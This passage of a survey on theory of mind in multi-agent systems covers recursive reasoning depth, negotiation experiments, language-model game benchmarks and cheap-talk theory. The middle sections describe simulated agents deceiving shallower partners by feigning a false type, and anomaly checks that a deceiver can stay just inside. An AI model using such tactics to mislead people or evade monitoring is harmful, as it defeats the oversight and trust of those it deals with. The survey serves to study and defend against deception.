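Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore cut the chain off at a fixed depth. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines a depth-0 agent as one with beliefs only about the physical world, and a depth-k agent as one with beliefs about the world and about a model of a depth k−1 agent. A depth-0 agent treats other agents as noise. A program can solve the depth-0 case first, use the solution to predict that agent's actions at depth 1, and work upwards. The amount of computation grows quickly with depth. If an agent considers ten models at each level, depth 3 requires it to solve about a thousand POMDPs, each of which may be hard.

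A more traditional approach avoids the chain by assuming an equilibrium, in which every player responds as well as possible to the others. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi objected that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and that an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do when another player departs from it. Modelling the other agent directly solves both problems but requires all this calculation.

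### Why an agent cannot model one deeper than itself

A depth-k agent considers only models of other agents with depth less than k. If it meets an agent of depth k+1, all of its candidate models are wrong, and Bayesian updating can only shift probability among them. The same problem arises in inverse planning when the true goal is missing from the candidates.

Making the list longer does not solve the problem, because the deeper agent has a complete model of the shallower one. To represent the deeper agent correctly, the shallower agent would need a model that contained a complete model of itself, including the model it was trying to build. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the self-reference in the proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem, which show that some tasks are beyond any formal system or computer program.

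Despite this limit, an agent can predict some of a deeper agent's behaviour without understanding its reasoning. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects an opponent to play paper out of habit will also beat a depth-3 opponent who chose paper by reasoning. An agent can also learn an opponent's tendencies from experience, but a deeper opponent can work out what the agent will learn and plan around it.

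### Negotiating in Colored Trails

De Weerd and colleagues tested how much depth of reasoning helps in Colored Trails, a board game for studying negotiation. Three simulated players start at the centre of a 5-by-5 board of coloured tiles, each with a goal tile and four coloured chips. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. A player scores 50 points for reaching its goal or loses 10 for each tile it falls short, and gains 5 for each unused chip.

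Two of the players, the allocator and the competitor, each propose a trade to the third, the responder, at the same time. The responder accepts whichever offer helps it more, or neither. All three can see the board, the chips and everyone's goals, but not how the others reason.

One of their examples shows what each additional layer does:

- A depth-0 allocator relies on how often the responder has accepted each offer in the past. It sees no difference between two offers that would each raise its own score by 70, although one would raise the responder's score by 55 and the other would lower it by 10.
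- A depth-1 allocator knows that the responder would reject the second offer, and expects a depth-0 competitor to choose between the two at random. Giving the responder 55 points would leave a 25% chance of losing the deal, so an offer worth 75 to the allocator has an expected value of only 56.25. Giving the responder 60 leaves the allocator with 70 and makes the deal certain.
- A depth-2 allocator expects the competitor to reason in this way and offer the responder 60. If the allocator matches that offer, it has an even chance of gaining 65, worth 32.5 on average. If it offers more, it is sure of the deal but gains only 5. It therefore matches.

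The agents also kept track of how well each depth predicted the competitor, and could fall back on a shallower one. After 1,000 practice games, the researchers recorded the score in one more game, and averaged this score over 5,000 runs.

When the board, chips and goals never changed, deeper theory of mind added little. Against a depth-0 competitor, a depth-0 allocator gained 14.8 points from negotiating and a depth-1 allocator 16.8. Depths 2 and 3 brought further gains if the competitor also used theory of mind, but depth 4 brought none. When every game had a new board, new chips and new goals, the depth-0 allocator gained nothing. It had no experience of the board, so it asked for all the responder's chips and offered none. A depth-1 allocator facing the same competitor gained 22.0 points because it could work out what the responder would accept on an unfamiliar board.

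Part of this contrast comes from the design. The depth-0 agent keeps separate records for each arrangement of the board, and there are 5²⁵ ways to colour the tiles. A learner that generalised across similar boards would presumably have done better, even without any theory of mind. The comparison still supports the general point that attributing goals helps most where past behaviour is a poor guide.

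The responder gained the most from the negotiators' reasoning. On a fixed board, two depth-0 negotiators gained an average of 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. Two depth-2 negotiators gained 14.4 each and the responder gained 28.1. The total rose from about 51 to 57, but the extra points went to the responder because each negotiator expected its rival to make a good offer. Kindness doesn't explain the better offers, since a depth-2 negotiator facing a depth-0 rival was no more generous than a depth-1 negotiator, and the extra layer of reasoning helped only the negotiator that used it.

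Everyone's goals are public in Colored Trails, so the game leaves out the main difficulty of a used-car sale, which is that people can gain by pretending to want something else.

### How a deeper agent deceives

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer whose choices show a seller which item the buyer prefers. Buyers that could predict the seller's inferences feigned interest in the item they liked less. Sellers that could foresee this gave less weight to the buyers' choices. The deception and suspicion came from each side seeking reward while modelling the other, without either behaviour being programmed in.

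Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP* (the first character is the Hebrew letter aleph), studied deception in more detail and proposed a defence. They define a deceptive policy by four conditions:

1. The deceiver does at least as well with this policy as with any other, including an honest one.
2. For some period, the victim considers a false type at least as likely as the deceiver's true type.
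3. The false belief makes the victim act in a way that benefits the deceiver and costs the victim. The true cost is the gap between what the victim gets and what it would have got had it seen through the trick. The victim can't calculate this, so the researchers compare its actual reward with the reward it expected.
4. The deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, so the victim does not notice.

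The fourth condition suits a study of agents that reason at unequal depths, but it is too narrow for a general definition. A car seller can hide a faulty gearbox from a buyer who reasons as deeply as he does but hasn't seen the mechanic's report. Other definitions do not require a difference in depth.

The main example is an ultimatum game that lasts 12 rounds. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. The game has mixed motives because both players want a deal, but each wants the larger share.

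Alon and colleagues count depth from −1 instead of 0, so their numbers are one lower than those above.

| Player | What it models | Depth as counted above | Depth in Alon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sender | Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Ordinary receiver | The sender's type | 1 | 0 |
| Strategic sender | The receiver's beliefs about the sender | 2 | 1 |
| Sceptical receiver | The strategic sender's attempt to mislead | 3 | 2 |

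There are two kinds of simple sender. One makes offers at random. The other has a threshold of either 0.1 or 0.5, the smallest share it wants to keep. It begins with an offer close to zero, then offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance.

The ordinary receiver knows about both kinds of sender and can usually tell from the first offer which one it faces. If the offer is close to zero, the sender probably has a threshold, and the receiver refuses until the offers stop improving. If the offer is higher, the sender is probably random, and the receiver accepts every offer because its answer does not affect the next one.

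The strategic sender, labelled depth 1, can simulate all of this. It also has a threshold, but the receiver would bargain if the sender revealed this. So it opens with a fairly generous offer that a simple sender with a threshold would be very unlikely to make, and the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The strategic sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability, so a long run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence of the same length. The receiver held its false belief for all 12 rounds.

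On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5. The sender gave up some money in the first round to take more in later ones.

The trick works because the receiver believes the sender might be random, and bargaining with a random sender is pointless. If the receiver ruled out random senders, the strategic sender would need to imitate some other type that the receiver treats more favourably than its own.

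### Noticing that no model fits

The receiver can use Bayes' rule to rank the sender types on its list, but the ranking doesn't show whether even the best one fits badly. Alon and colleagues add a separate check for this. With it, a receiver that cannot work out what a deeper-reasoning sender is planning can still notice that none of the senders it knows about would behave this way.

In every round, the receiver simulates 200 games with each type on its list and makes two comparisons:

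- **The pattern of offers.** The receiver compresses the actual sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary program for shrinking files, and does the same with the simulated sequences. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so if a supposedly random sender keeps making the same offer, the difference shows.
- **The total reward.** The receiver compares what it has earned so far with what it earned in the simulated games.

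If either result falls too far outside the simulated range, the receiver rules that type out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops modelling the sender and refuses all further offers, so both players get nothing. Game theorists call this policy a grim trigger.

A rough calculation shows why the second comparison detects what Bayes' rule misses. Suppose the sender offers 0.4 once and then 0.1 eleven times, and the receiver accepts every offer. The receiver earns 1.5. With a random sender it would earn 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so 1.5 is roughly four standard deviations too low. A random sender is as likely to produce this sequence as any other, but very few sequences add up to so little.

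The threat works because the deceiver reasons more deeply than the receiver. It can simulate the receiver, so it knows the receiver will carry out the punishment and changes its behaviour in advance. In the simulations, strategic senders still pretended to be random, but they varied their offers and made some higher ones to keep the receiver's total within the limits. Eventually this was no longer profitable, and they triggered the punishment. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

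A smaller gap does not always leave the receiver better off. The researchers take a deceived receiver's payoff to be 0.1 per round. Against a strategic sender with a threshold of 0.1, most combinations of settings gave the receiver more than that, and the best gave twice as much. Against one with a threshold of 0.5, the receiver usually got less than 0.1, because the punishment started early and both players then earned nothing. The only combination that gave it more had both settings at 0.1, which allows wide limits. The receiver gives up some of its payoff to make deception unprofitable, which makes more sense if the deceiver can avoid the game or will meet the same receiver again.

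The defence also ends some games with innocent partners. A receiver that simply accepts a random sender's offers earns about 0.5 per round. With the checks on, it earned about 0.4 even at mild settings, because it sometimes mistook a random sender for an impostor and ended the game. The chance of a false alarm stayed below one half only when the limits were wide, and a false alarm was almost certain when they were narrow. One reason is that the receiver repeats the checks every round and never reconsiders a type it has ruled out. If the limits exclude the lowest and highest tenth of simulated totals, a random sender has a 20% chance of failing in any one round, and it has to pass twelve times.

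Choosing the settings is difficult because the receiver has no model of the deceiver to test them on. It can estimate how often it will wrongly accuse the types it knows, but not how often it will miss a type it doesn't know. The settings that worked best against one strategic sender were not the best against the other or against a random sender.

A deceiver that knows the limits of the checks can also stay just inside them. Alon and colleagues assume that the strategic sender knows exactly how the checks work, and describe the result as an instance of Goodhart's law, where a measure loses its value once people aim at it. The checks still limit the damage, since a sender that perfectly imitated a random one would have to be equally generous. But a patient deceiver could behave well until the last round, when the receiver has no future offers left to refuse.

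A failed check does not prove deception. The partner may be unusually erratic, or the receiver may have started with the wrong idea of how ordinary partners behave. The check on total reward even reacts to a partner who is more generous than expected, unless the designer switches that off. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, which would allow a milder response. A warning might be enough if the players could talk.

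Another test of the defence used a zero-sum game in which one player knows which of two payoff tables applies and the other has to guess from that player's moves. An informed player that reasoned more levels deep than its opponent misled it with the first move and came out about 7 points per round ahead on average. An opponent that reasoned one level deeper than the informed player saw through the bluff and won 2 points per round. When the informed player used the defence, it detected that its opponent's moves did not fit any model it had and switched to the policy with the best guaranteed result, which left both players with 0 points.

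### Excessive suspicion

The strategic sender succeeds because the ordinary receiver cannot model it. The obvious remedy is a sceptical receiver that can. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated one in the same 12-round game.

The receiver did well against the strategic sender it was built to face. It recognised this sender and sometimes deceived it in return, refusing low offers as though its threshold were higher than it was. Some senders then offered more, and the gap between the players narrowed.

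With simpler partners, the sceptical receiver made mistakes that an ordinary receiver would not. It needed about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while the ordinary receiver needed two, because it also expected random offers from a deceiver. A simple sender with a threshold caused more trouble. This sender opens by offering nothing, which a strategic sender pretending to be random would not do, so the sceptical receiver concluded that the offers were random and accepted most of them. A few refusals would have brought better offers, but the receiver expected no benefit from refusing, so it never got the evidence that would have corrected its mistake.

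The researchers compare this to waving at a friend in the street who doesn't wave back. The simplest explanation is that the friend didn't see you. With another layer of reasoning, you might conclude that the friend saw you and chose to ignore you. With one more, you might conclude that the friend followed you there to upset you by ignoring you. The researchers propose that paranoia may sometimes come from too much reasoning about other minds, whereas many accounts attribute it to too little. So far this is a hypothesis from simulations that involved no patients.

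In these simulations, the trouble came as much from a rigid assumption as from depth. The sceptical receiver assumed that any sender with a threshold reasoned exactly one level below it, so it had no model of a simple sender. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP does not require this assumption, because it lets an agent consider models of every lower depth. The negotiators in Colored Trails could also switch to shallower reasoning when it predicted better, and most people who played against Buergi and colleagues' programs adjusted similarly. However, considering more lower depths requires more calculation and does not protect an agent against one that reasons more deeply than it does. Alon lists the choice of how deeply to reason among the problems still to solve.

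### Cooperation or exploitation

Deeper reasoning helps an agent predict others, but how it uses the prediction depends on the game. In Colored Trails, the negotiators had to win over a responder whose goals they knew, and two layers of reasoning led to deals that were better for the group as a whole. In the ultimatum game, the sender could gain by hiding its type, so an extra layer let it take more from a receiver that trusted its own inferences. The Colored Trails results would probably change if the negotiators could conceal their goals. In earlier simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, two agents without full information took turns making offers, and deeper reasoning did not reliably raise their scores. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the unchanging board, which gives an agent without theory of mind more chances to learn.

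The difference in reasoning depth between two agents matters as well as the depth itself. The strategic sender exploited an ordinary receiver but gained less from a sceptical one. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that even language-model agents with a shared goal coordinated worse when their depths were mismatched, because they reasoned too much or too little about each other. An agent that estimated its partner's depth from earlier rounds and adjusted to it coordinated better in a matrix game, two navigation tasks and Overcooked.

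It is easier to estimate how deeply a partner reasons when the partner has no reason to hide it. Two cooks sharing a kitchen, for example, both benefit if each can tell how the other thinks. The strategic sender in the ultimatum game did have a reason to hide its depth, because it made its money by passing for a sender that did not think at all.

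## Predicting another agent and acting on the prediction

An agent can know what its opponent is about to do and still lose. Researchers who test language models therefore try to separate three abilities:

- recognising a mental state, such as answering that Sally thinks the marble is in her basket;
- forecasting an action, such as predicting that the opponent will play rock;
- choosing well given the forecast, which in this case means playing paper.

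People who have one of these abilities usually have the others, but language models may not. In most of the tests below, the model plays a game without messages, so it can learn about its opponent only from the opponent's moves.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that made the same move every time. If the program always played rock, the model only had to notice this and play paper. Several open models instead played all three options about equally often, which is safe against an unknown opponent but wins only a third of the rounds against one that never changes its move. Yet these models nearly always predicted the program's next move correctly when asked.

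The researchers distinguish two kinds of theory of mind:

- Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict the behaviour of others. Its measure is the distance between predicted and actual actions, which in these games is the percentage of wrong predictions. The definition also allows predictions about beliefs, intentions and emotions, so it covers both recognising and forecasting.
- Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to another agent during an interaction by responding rationally to its behaviour. Its measure is regret, which is the reward that the best policy against this partner would have earned, minus the reward that the agent did earn.

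A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against constant rock, a random player earns 0 on average and could have earned 1, so its regret is 1 per round. The last column of the table gives the regret each player would have had if it had always chosen the best response to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
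| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Predicting well does not guarantee playing well, or vice versa. Llama 2 predicted almost as well as the simple program but played hardly better than chance. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, played very well but predicted badly, and would have done much worse if it had followed its predictions.

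The researchers had asked for predictions and choices in separate prompts, so the models may have failed to consider the opponent when choosing. To test this, the researchers included the prediction in the prompt for the choice, which reduced Llama 3 70B's regret from 0.44 to 0.26. Telling the model what the opponent was actually about to play should have reduced regret to zero, but it was still 0.24. Also telling the model to maximise its reward brought regret down to 0.15, still above the simple program's 0.08. The researchers suspect that the models have trouble reasoning over a long record of play. The prisoner's dilemma results fit this explanation, since deleting the record from the last of these prompts cut regret from 0.77 to 0.21. But in rock-paper-scissors, the same deletion raised regret to 1.28, which is worse than random play.

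Correctly predicting the next move is also not always enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 predicted 89% of the moves of tit-for-tat-style partners, which responded to its last move. Its regret was still 4.8 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program. Against such a partner, an agent has to work out how its current choice will affect the partner's later moves.

### The dispute over story tests

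Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". These benchmarks imitate tests for people, such as the Sally–Anne story. It is reasonable to assume that a child who can predict where Sally will look would also use this knowledge when playing with her. Language models reason less consistently, and can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer. A high score on stories is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act with a partner. They want benchmarks in which models interact with new partners and are scored separately on predicting those partners and adapting to them.

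Riemer and colleagues discuss several objections. If an AI system only advises people, good predictions may be all it needs. They accept this, but reply that people would usually want it to recommend an action too, and that people need to know how well it acts before letting it act alone. Some game theorists would say that the models were right to play a safe equilibrium. The researchers agree that this is best when every player is an ideal AI agent, but against people, who make mistakes, it gives up rewards that an adaptive player would earn. They add that people may not want an AI system to adapt to them if it is their adversary, which is another reason to measure how well it can. They also concede that further training would easily fix the failures in these small games, but most services do not retrain the model for each user, so it has to adapt within the conversation.

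Since then, *DialToM* (2026) has built the distinction into a test on dialogues, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has called it the "knowing-doing gap".

Some later results partly support the use of story tests. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a gap using stories alone, by scoring each type of question separately. On one set of stories, Llama 3.1 8B recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have produced better predictions. The model's overall score of 51.5% hid both results. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised correct predictions to 63.2%, so much of the problem was that the model did not use what it had recognised. Llama 2's failure at rock-paper-scissors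 came at a later step, between predicting and choosing a move, which a story test that asks only for predictions cannot detect.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models the same problems as questions and as tasks. For the questions, a model read a story and said what each character believed. For the tasks, it had to create those beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief, for example, it would have to get her out of the room before moving the marble. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief problems were about eight times lower when it had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well in both versions and succeeded in roughly 80% of all the tasks, more than the people in the study. The gap that Riemer and colleagues found in older models may therefore be closing.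 However, the characters in these tasks did only what the model told them to do, unlike an opponent with its own plans.

### Asking for a forecast first

If a model can forecast another player's move but does not use the forecast, an obvious remedy is to make it state its forecast before it chooses. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options. The fair solution is to take turns. When the researchers had GPT-4 predict the other player's move first, it began to alternate in the sixth round.

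*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people. The agents were repeated runs of four models, so the large number shows how consistently those models behave but provides little evidence about other models.

One of the two games was the inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The models and people always played the employee. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's past choices and accounted for how its own choices affected the employee's expectations.

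| Model | Payoff per round, choice only | Payoff per round, forecast first | Accuracy of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | Better than chance |

People earned 0.55 on average. GPT-5, which already reasons before it answers, earned 0.53 without being asked for a forecast. People, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with a forecast did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

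Surprisingly, all three models gained a lot from making a forecast, even though only GPT-4.1's forecasts were any good (last column). Forecasting may have helped by making the models repeat themselves less, since a player that varies its choices is harder to exploit even if it has no idea what the employer will do next. When not asked for a forecast, DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, so the employer could easily learn to inspect them. When asked, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds and switched between the options far more often. Groups that switched more also tended to earn more.

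Asking a model to predict its opponent's move before acting doesn't always improve its play. Xie and colleagues tested this in their hide-and-seek game, where a player gains or loses one point in each of 50 rounds. They compared a prompt that asked only for an action with a longer one that also asked for the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply. Against an opponent that modelled how others learn, GPT-5.4 scored about 9 points higher per match with the longer prompt as the hider, but the prompt had no clear effect when it was the seeker. Against a program that repeats a winning move and changes after a loss, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower with the longer prompt as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider.

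### Adapting to deeper opponents

Sohail and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors to test whether players adapt to an opponent's depth of reasoning. The opponents were programs that reasoned at depth 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds. The researchers renamed the options J, Q and Z for the language models, which tend to favour some of the usual names.

GPT-5 outscored people against every opponent, and its scores rose as the opponents became deeper. People's scores fell slightly against deeper opponents, and DeepSeek's fell steeply. Asking DeepSeek for a forecast made its decline less steep but did not raise its overall score.

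The researchers estimated how the players were reasoning by fitting a model in which a player keeps revising its estimate of the opponent's depth. A similar model explained people's choices in Buergi and colleagues' study. By this estimate, GPT-5 usually reasoned exactly one level deeper than whichever opponent it faced, while people and DeepSeek did so reliably only against depth-0 opponents.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 adapted its play, but weaker evidence of how it did so. The analysis left out almost half the rounds, in which the fitted model did not clearly identify one depth. Agents that more often adapted correctly did not score significantly higher. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the language models had a written record of the last ten rounds and no time limit, while people had three seconds and no record.

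The inspection game also gives reason for caution, because a model of sophisticated reasoning can fit a player's choices well even if the player's expectations are wrong. The most sophisticated of the models the researchers fitted assumes that a player considers how its own choices influence the opponent. This model best described people and GPT-5, and also Gemini when it had to forecast first, but Gemini's forecasts were worse than chance.

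### Why payoff does not reveal beliefs

Suppose the opponent in hide-and-seek will go left with probability 0.6. One seeker correctly forecasts 0.6 and another forecasts 0.95. Both search left and win 60% of the time, so their payoffs do not show whose forecast was better. A third seeker always forecasts 0.5, which is more accurate than the second seeker's forecast (a squared error of only 0.01, against about 0.12). But the third seeker has no reason to prefer left, so it guesses and wins half the time, less often than the second.

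A player can also earn payoff by following simple habits, such as repeating whatever won last time, or by being unpredictable, as in the inspection game. To find out whether a player tracks beliefs, researchers have to measure its beliefs separately from its payoff and compare them with the truth, as Xie and colleagues did with their programmed opponents.

Their tests of GPT-5.4 show where the difficulty lies:

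- When the researchers supplied the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the probability of its next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. The calculation itself was within its ability.
- When GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's belief about its own next move and then use that belief, it chose the best action in 36 of 54 cases. When the researchers supplied the correct belief, it did so in 52.
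- When they supplied a belief from a different match, its choices were much worse than with the correct one. It was therefore using the content of the belief, and did not benefit merely from having a number to work with.

GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief but could not reliably infer one from the record of play. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before forecasting made no clear difference to its forecasts. The record did contain useful information, since a predictor trained on other matches had about a third of GPT-5.4's forecasting error. Unlike GPT-5.4, however, that predictor had been trained on these kinds of opponents.

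Using the supplied belief did not require deep reasoning either. If a seeker expects the hider to go left, the seeker will probably go left, so the hider should go right. The 54 cases also came from only six matches.

This failure differs from the one Riemer and colleagues found, in which Llama 3 often chose badly even when it knew the opponent's next move. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model in Xie and colleagues' study, had a similar problem. Before training, it named the correct reply to its own forecast in only 394 of 1,000 rounds as a seeker. In a separate check, GPT-5.4's replies matched its forecasts in every case, so its main weakness was forecasting.

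The result also seems to conflict with Sohail and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 correctly tracked how deeply its opponents reasoned, but both can be right if GPT-5 played well using patterns in the last ten rounds, without an accurate picture of what the opponent believed. Sohail and colleagues inferred the tracking from a model fitted to GPT-5's choices and did not measure its expectations directly. Xie and colleagues did, by asking for forecasts and comparing them with the truth.

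The studies also differ in that GPT-5 played live matches of 40 rounds, whereas GPT-5.4 judged recorded matches of ten, which gave it less to learn from. Estimating an opponent's depth may also be easier than stating its belief as an exact probability. The main disagreement is over how to interpret the results. Sohail and colleagues describe theirs as signs that the models reason about other minds, but accept that choices alone cannot reveal the mechanism. Xie and colleagues say that good play shows adaptation and is not, by itself, evidence of theory of mind. Their stricter reading is better supported, especially as Gemini earned more while forecasting worse than chance. A direct test would be to ask the same model for forecasts during live games against opponents of known depth.

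### Guesses that have to predict

An engineer can also build the missing inference around the language model. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, did this with an agent based on GPT-4. The agent writes guesses about another player's strategy in ordinary language, such as "always plays rock", and keeps a score for each:

1. GPT-4 proposes a guess after reading the record of play and the best earlier guesses.
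2. For each of the leading guesses, it predicts what the other player will do next.
3. After the other player moves, a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. The guess's score moves 30% of the way towards that number.
4. Once a guess scores above 0.7, the agent plans on the assumption that it is true, until its score falls below 0.7 again.

If a guess's score starts at 0, consecutive correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, so it takes four to pass the threshold. One mistake would then reduce the score to 0.23. This resembles Bayesian updating over a list of types, except that GPT-4 writes the list and can add to it.

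The researchers tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of games in which several players move around a map. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the agent earned about zero or less while looking for a good guess, and consistently won after a guess had passed the threshold. It beat the other language-model agents in every scenario of that game, including one that used the same planning method without the guesses. Without the scoring, GPT-4 identified the right strategy only some of the time. Scoring guesses outside the model makes up for some of its unreliability in learning from a record.

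The exception was the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent did better than the other language-model agents, but OPRE, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, earned the most overall. Simple rules such as tit-for-tat do well in this game against many kinds of partner, so there is less to gain from working out which kind it is. GPT-4 also wasted time walking across the map for items when closer ones were available. Its guesses about partners were often good, so in this game it needed other improvements more than a better model of the other player.

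The guesses also describe strategies within one game. Knowing that a player always plays rock doesn't help predict how they will negotiate, but knowing that they are greedy or dislike risk might. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, tested whether language models can infer such motives. In a game about predicting other players' choices, the best models were nearly as accurate as people, but their accuracy did not improve over the rounds, so they were not learning from the players they observed. In an inspection game, people could apply what they had seen of a player's motives to a new situation, but the models failed to. The models may have predicted well by using general knowledge of how people behave, which would be less useful against a player with unusual motives.

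## When a stated intention carries information

In most of the games so far, players could learn about each other only from their moves. If they can talk, one player can ask another what it wants or what it will do. The answer carries information only if a player with different goals or plans would have answered differently. Whether it would have depends largely on what each kind of player gains from being believed.

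### Cheap talk and babbling

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that selfish people can have an incentive to tell the truth even when talk is non-binding and has no direct effect on payoffs. Listeners act on what they hear, and their actions do affect payoffs. If the listener's mistake would also hurt the speaker, even a ruthless speaker will tell the truth. Some economists conclude that selfish people have no incentive to be truthful in cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin call a confusion.

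In their example, a job applicant knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm can offer her a demanding job or an easier one. Suppose the easier job would bore her if her ability is high, and the demanding one would overwhelm her if it is low. She will then report her ability truthfully, and the firm will believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

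Even in the first case, what the applicant says may carry no information. If the firm ignores everything she says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, the firm is right to ignore her. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, known as the babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one.

Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. In practice, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, for example, "Why would she want me to think that?" They may decide the speaker has a motive to lie, but they don't pretend not to understand her.

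### How much a biased speaker can convey

A speaker often wants the listener to be nearly right, but slightly wrong in the speaker's favour. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that talk can still convey information in such cases, provided it is vague.

Suppose a department head knows what share t of a budget her project needs. The finance director considers every value of t from 0 to 1 equally likely. He chooses the share y that the project will get. He wants y to equal t, and loses (y − t)² if it doesn't. She wants a little more than the project needs, so she loses (y − t − b)², where b is her bias. Both know that b is 0.1.

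An exact figure from her would not be credible. If the director took it at face value, she would add 0.1 to the truth. If he subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2, and so on. But suppose she can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some value c:

1. On hearing "low", the director knows that t is between 0 and c, so he grants the average, c/2. On hearing "high", he grants (1 + c)/2.
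2. If the project needs exactly c, the head must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise, she would also want to switch messages when the need was just above or just below c.
3. She is indifferent if the share she wants, c + b, lies halfway between the two grants. This means that c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3, and the grants are 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If her project needs 0.2, she wants 0.3. She would exaggerate slightly if she could, but she can exaggerate only by saying "high". She says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

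With more than two messages, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. Three ranges therefore fit between 0 and 1 only if b is less than 1/12. The table shows the most that the head can convey at different levels of bias.

| Bias b | Ranges the head can distinguish | Director's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every value | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 |
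| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.083 |

The head's average loss is the director's plus b². With b = 0.1, she loses 0.041 on average if they use the two messages and 0.093 if they babble. If she could commit to reporting the exact truth, she would lose only 0.01. Her temptation to exaggerate therefore leaves both of them worse off. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in Crawford and Sobel's proof that such equilibria exist, but corrected the proof and confirmed the theorem.

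These are upper limits, and real conversations may convey less. Farrell and Rabin describe a consultant who knows which of two projects is worth doing. She wants the firm to hire her as a well-paid manager who chooses the project, but it will hire her for less if she reveals the answer first. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals it anyway, but only if the firm interprets every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the projects. People may also convey more than the theory allows, since Farrell and Rabin note that they seem to lie less than it predicts.

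### Statements about future actions

The applicant's ability and the project's needs are settled before anyone speaks. A stated intention is different, because the speaker can still change her mind, and the listener's reaction may give her a reason to. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests:

- A statement is **self-signalling** if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then.
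- A statement is **self-committing** if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to do what she said.

Suppose two colleagues want to have dinner together and like several restaurants equally. If one says "I'm going to the Thai place," her statement passes both tests. She would not want to send her colleague there if she were going elsewhere, and if he believes her, she will want to go there herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both tests, because a player who plans to defect also gains from being believed, and would still prefer to defect once believed.

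### Aumann's stag hunt argument

The two tests give different results in the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch hares alone. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

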